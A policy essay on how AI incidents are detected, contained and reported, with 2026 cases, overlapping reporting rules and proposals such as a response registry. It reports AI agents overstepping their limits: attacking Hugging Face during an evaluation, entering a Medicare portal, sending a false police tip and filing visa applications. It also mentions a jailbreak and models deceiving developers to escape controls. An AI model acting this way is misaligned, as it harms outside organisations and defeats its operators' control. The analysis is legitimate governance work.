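Detecting incidents is mainly the developer's job while it is training or testing a model, because the developer has the records of what its agents did. An organisation whose system the agents enter also has records, but these may not show which developer the agents belonged to.

Containing an AI incident takes both the developer, which can stop its agents, and the affected organisation, which can disconnect its system. Neither can give the other orders, and nobody is in overall charge as an incident commander is at a large fire. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* also reports a warning from participants in a federal workshop that agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can react. Victoria's bushfire commissioners wanted firefighting aircraft to take off without waiting for a request, and the same approach suits AI agents.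 Under voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026, a developer's systems would automatically shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones.

The developer also decides when to tell the victims and, unless a law applies, whether to tell a government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes a formal report to a designated authority from the continuing exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A company could report every incident to the government without warning competitors whose systems may have the same fault. Developers voluntarily share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

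Outside investigators without legal powers need a developer's permission to see its records. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). They also want an independent board to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they are complying with the accord. That could help, although assessing general compliance differs from investigating a specific incident.

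Each company also decides which lessons to apply. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISSI, plans to revise its guidance on incident response and set up a group where organisations can share lessons, but it can't make developers follow the guidance or apply the lessons.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other people to use. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give the main dates:

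- **11–13 July:** OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published its report, and the research groups METR and Redwood published theirs.

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified the agents as its own, and only OpenAI could stop them. A reporting deadline would not have shortened this delay, because OpenAI could not have reported its agents' involvement before discovering it.

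If Hugging Face could have sent one notice to every frontier developer on 16 July, with enough detail for each to search its own records, OpenAI might have found the match sooner. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to set up channels through which affected organisations can reach them. (NSA is the National Security Agency, CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency, and "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) These channels would help, but a single shared one would be better, because a victim that doesn't know whose agents attacked it would otherwise have to contact every company in turn.

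The full reports came 37 days after OpenAI had made the connection. That is quick for an investigation, but another developer running similar tests in July needed a warning sooner. A page of advice explaining which precaution had failed would have been enough. METR and Redwood gave the public an account that did not come only from OpenAI, but the records they needed were largely OpenAI's own, and unlike a royal commission, they could not summon witnesses or documents.

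### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, 84 days after the breach by TechRadar's count. Until then, Services Australia, which runs the portal, had no notice from OpenAI that would have prompted it to check its records or consider whether anyone else needed to know.

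The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it then took to report it. If OpenAI discovered the access after 80 days and reported it four days later, a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have saved one day. If it discovered the access after one week and waited another 11 weeks to report it, the same rule would have saved 74 days.

On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not detect this for 72 days, and told the department in early October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the police criticised the delay in both detection and reporting. Almost all of the delay came before detection, so a strict deadline for notice would have achieved very little.

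A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to review test records. If a rule had required developers to review the records of every test with internet access within seven days, and the review had worked, Anthropic would have found the tip about 65 days earlier. Reviewing that quickly costs money and will produce some false alarms. A developer could label an early notice provisional and correct it later, and that notice would still be more useful to a police force or a health agency than a polished account in the autumn.

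Late discovery is common across the industry. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May involving its Gemini model. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months later, sometimes only because independent researchers had found them. In September, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A company's own framework can make its reports more regular, but the company can also change it.

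### Washington's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) explains that Anthropic had already been cautious about Mythos 5's hacking abilities and had given controlled access to people who defend computer systems.

The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The government was more broadly worried about misuse of advanced hacking abilities, including by well-resourced states. *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes officials' fear that attackers could use such models against banks, hospitals and energy networks. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and did not unlock everything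 the model could do. Access returned on 30 June, 18 days later, after the company and the government reached an agreement.

Both sides could have been right about the jailbreak, because one that works on a single kind of request is narrow but still dangerous if that request helps someone break into a hospital's network. To settle the argument, they needed to know how much the jailbreak helped an attacker who already had other tools, how many people could use it, and how soon Anthropic could fix it. They had no standard process for answering these questions. Hersman calls the result a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along.

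The length of a suspension matters as much as the decision to impose one. Suppose losing the models costs their users $20 million a day, and the feared attack would cost $6 billion (both figures are illustrative). A three-day suspension costs $60 million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least one percentage point. An 18-day suspension costs $360 million, so it would have to lower the chance by at least six points. A government can reasonably suspend a model for a few days while engineers test a possible flaw, but it should have to give fresh reasons to extend the suspension. The quick hearings in the FRONTIER Act would help with this.

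Hersman thinks the government's conduct seemed punitive and arbitrary. She is arguing for a new body to handle such cases, and officials may have had secret information that made their action more reasonable. But Stretton wanted Victoria's fire authority to show that a local policy was dangerous before overriding it, and a similar public test would have been useful here. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the 18-day suspension was too long or too short.

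### Who has to be told, and how soon

A developer has to work out which of several overlapping rules apply to an incident. The table also includes a federal rule, still pending in late 2026, for companies in critical sectors such as health and energy.

| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control that causes an injury | 15 days from discovery | In force |
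| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident, such as serious harm to health or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | In force, though the code is voluntary |
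| October 2026 practices | Affected parties, then CAISSI and NSA | A control incident or near-miss | None fixed | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal officials | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | No published rule or penalty |
| Pending CISA rule | CISA | A substantial cyber incident at a company in a critical sector | 72 hours | Expected in early 2027 |

California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report must go to a suitable authority, such as the police. Its definition of a critical safety incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Published accounts of the Hugging Face and Medicare cases do not mention injuries, so California's reporting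 duty would probably have applied only if those cases met the deception criteria.

The October practices cover many more incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. If an attacker directed the agent, the event is not a control incident, although it may be an ordinary cyber incident. The distinction helps engineers because a model that goes beyond its task needs a different remedy from one that follows an attacker's instructions, but the organisation whose system the model enters needs help in both cases.

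According to the National Law Review's summary, a developer should respond to a control incident by notifying the organisations whose systems its agents compromised, including any used only to reach the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. After making any reports the law requires, it should voluntarily tell CAISSI and NSA what the agents did and why. It should also inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", a phrase quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company could claim to have met that standard whether it delayed out of caution or was just slow.

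TechRadar's contributor complains that the practices are written for developers, while the victims were not training or testing any agents. The complaint is partly fair, because the practices cover notifying victims but offer little to an organisation that has not been notified. He advises such organisations to keep their own records where an agent can't alter them, and to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim rather than evidence. His firm works in this field and may benefit from the advice, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

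### What the Super Intelligence Force demanded

In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's real website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that leaders of the Super Intelligence Force then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

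Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the Force regarded disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account cited by Stan. Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, used the visa applications to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

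A statement to the press cannot create a legal duty by itself, so the call for immediate notice in late 2026 was a political demand, although headlines called it a mandate. Developers still had good reason to comply because they had seen the government take two of Anthropic's models offline in June.

The Force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary in the defence department, to design a reporting system. In November he described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The Force's 120 days, counted from its first meeting, end in mid-February 2027.

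### One incident under all the rules

Suppose an AI developer in California, which follows the EU's code, tests an agent running on a frontier model it already sells in America and Europe. On 1 February 2027 the agent strays into the records system of a hospital group with sites in New York and Lyon. The developer discovers this on 22 February and tells the hospitals the same day. The table shows when the developer would have to report if nobody was hurt, if a patient was injured because staff could not see her records, and if a safeguard had stopped the agent before it got in. The table assumes the CISA rule is in force by then.

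| Rule | Nobody hurt | A patient injured | Agent stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no report | 9 March | No report |
| New York | Probably no report | 25 February | No report |
| EU code | 27 February, if the breach is serious | 27 February, if the breach is serious | Probably no report |
| October practices | Voluntary report | Voluntary report | Voluntary report |
| Super Intelligence Force | 22 February | 22 February | Unclear |
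| CISA rule, for the hospitals | 25 February, if the incident is substantial | 25 February, if the incident is substantial | No report |

If the patient is injured, the developer would write to California, New York, the EU, the Force, CAISSI, NSA and the hospitals. Each might want different facts in a different format. If nobody is hurt, most of the legal duties disappear, even though the agent did the same thing. Whether anyone is injured may depend on luck, such as whether a patient needed treatment while the records were unavailable.

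Near-misses are the largest gap in incident reporting. Only voluntary practices clearly cover them, even though a near-miss may offer the most useful lesson by showing which safeguard worked. Hoefer cites recent work by GovAI, a research group, that recommends extending reporting rules to near-misses and encouraging companies to report them early and candidly.

The hospitals' own deadline also depends on the developer. Under the pending rule, a company has 72 hours from when it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. If the hospitals have noticed nothing and the developer doesn't tell them, the 72 hours may never start. Everyone could also comply with every rule in the table without warning other developers that their agents might do the same.

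Governments could remove much of the duplication by agreeing on one form. The pending federal rule has an exception for companies that report to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. California can likewise accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own. These arrangements resemble a common hose thread because each authority keeps its powers and can accept the same report.

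Sending every report to one federal office would be simpler still, but it would create a single point of failure. CAISSI stopped publishing its safety reports in 2026, and an office that held all the incident reports could stop publishing too. As with building inspectors, several independent offices are also less likely than one to overlook an important report. A central store of candid reports would attract hackers, because it would describe every developer's weaknesses in one place. It would be safer to send a common form to several offices and hold back the most sensitive technical details until someone needs them.

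### Candour and liability

A useful report describes what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers already knew. A victim's lawyer or a prosecutor would want the same information. Hoefer thinks reports will therefore become more sensitive as they become more useful.

Suppose, for illustration, that four developers run similar tests and one has a near-miss. A candid report would save each of the four an expected $1 million by preventing a repeat, but would expose the company that wrote it to an expected $2 million in legal costs. Although the industry's total savings would be twice the legal costs, the reporting company would expect to lose $1 million. If legal protection cut its expected legal costs to $500,000, it would expect to gain $500,000 by reporting.

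Existing protection is uneven. Companies that voluntarily report to CISA receive some confidentiality (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, but CNA reported in November that the law would expire in December 2026. The October practices do not address privilege, the rule that keeps communications with lawyers confidential. The National Law Review's contributors advise companies to put investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. This is sensible for a company, but the resulting reports may leave out what other developers most need.

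Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that a new Justice Department task force will coordinate AI investigations and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. A developer asked to tell the Force everything immediately may reasonably wonder whether prosecutors will read it too.

Congress could prevent courts from using a company's incident report as evidence while leaving the underlying logs and witnesses available. Full immunity would go too far, because victims need compensation and a company should not escape liability by filing a form. Congress could also limit the evidence protection to companies that report on time. This protection would be most valuable for near-misses, where there is usually no one to compensate.

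### A group for sharing software flaws

The White House has set up a coordination group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share the software vulnerabilities that advanced models find. The Straits Times reports that the group includes developers of open-source models and is meant to prevent members from duplicating one another's work. President Trump ordered its creation in June.

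The group meets a real need. If a model finds a flaw in software that a thousand hospitals use, one warning can protect all of them. But the group's main purpose is to fix weaknesses before an attack. It would have helped Hugging Face only if members had already known about the flaw involved. The reported plan also does not specify who should act when a developer's own agents cause an incident.

Sharing details of a flaw before anyone has fixed it is also risky. If 50 organisations receive them and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. With five recipients it is about 5%. The group could first tell the software's maker and the few organisations that must act at once, then warn everyone else when a repair is ready.

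### A centre for classified threats

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body in which government and AI companies would exchange classified information, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies see suspicious requests to their models but don't know what hostile groups are trying to build. Intelligence agencies know more about the groups but less about what happens inside the models. Cyberattacks are common enough for companies to learn from experience, but biological attacks are rare, so developers have little besides shared information to guide them.

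Her argument for a permanent body is convincing. Arranging secure computers and staff with security clearances takes time, and the confusion in June showed the problem with starting during a crisis. The centre's speed is less certain. An engineer without clearance could not read a classified warning, and many frontier developers employ foreign citizens who may never receive clearance. Foreign victims such as Services Australia would also be excluded.

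The centre could reduce this delay by writing two versions of each warning at the same time. The unclassified one would tell developers what to block or look for, and the classified one would explain how the government knew. Officials would still have to approve the unclassified version, so the centre would need a deadline for their approval.

Secrecy could also conceal the centre's mistakes. The public would find it hard to tell whether the government had ignored a company's warning or had used a weak one to justify taking a model offline. Hersman wants strong civil liberties protections and sound governance, which would have to include an outside reviewer with access to the classified record.

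### A register of promises

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers concentrate on preventing harm in their safety policies and neglect what several organisations would do together if prevention failed. They neglect this because most of the benefit of one company's spare response capacity goes to others.

Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which a group had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When players didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Each expected the others to hold back. AI companies that disagree about how much risk is acceptable and don't know one another's plans may behave the same way.

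Other fields prepare in advance. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators use a standard scale for classifying incidents so that they don't have to argue over terms during an emergency. Mengesha wants something similar in a Scenario Response Registry, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with changing members writes a set of possible emergencies.
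2. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
4. Exercises and real incidents show which plans need changing.

Comparing AI developers' response plans would be especially valuable for finding where they rely on the same outside experts. Under mutual aid, five towns could each count on the same fire engines. Similarly, five developers could all plan to call one forensic firm that can handle only one large case at a time. Each plan would look sound on its own, and only someone who read all five would notice that the firm couldn't handle two large incidents at once.

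Companies might file vague plans or set the conditions for action so high that they never have to act. Mengesha proposes rewarding better plans, for instance with access to public computing resources, and requiring companies to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. The bond is the weaker proposal because it gives companies another reason to promise very little. Exercises would be harder to fake. For example, a developer that claims it can stop every copy of an agent within ten minutes could demonstrate this to an inspector.

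A registry would not guarantee cooperation, and Mengesha accepts that strong institutions able to enforce promises would be better. But a registry needs much less legal power and could start with a few companies and scenarios. It also suits an emergency like Hugging Face's, because developers could have agreed beforehand to search their records whenever one of them or a victim reported an incident.

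### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

If an American company's agent entered a Chinese power company's network by mistake, it might look like an attack by the American government. A quick message through the channel, saying that the agent belongs to a company and that the company has stopped it, could prevent retaliation.

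The US government could not send that message until it knew what had happened. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and Australia heard about the Medicare portal after twelve weeks. Governments can't share information through a diplomatic channel until companies provide it. An early denial could do harm if the US government later discovered that an American agent was responsible, so officials would need to be able to say "we don't know yet" and be believed.

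Secrecy is a greater problem between the United States and China than within one country. Each government would worry that describing an incident would reveal a weakness in its models or networks, or confirm that an attack had worked. The first messages could therefore be limited to the affected system, the time, whether the agent had stopped and whom to call. The two governments would also need common definitions. They do not yet use the same name for their talks, which the United States calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

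Most other countries have less in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose leading contributors include Chinese and British researchers, assessed 24 countries from public information. It found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, and that there were particular gaps in cross-border exchanges and exercises. A channel between two governments would not have helped Australia in June. Washington and Beijing could rehearse using their channel with an invented incident, then let other countries use the same short form.
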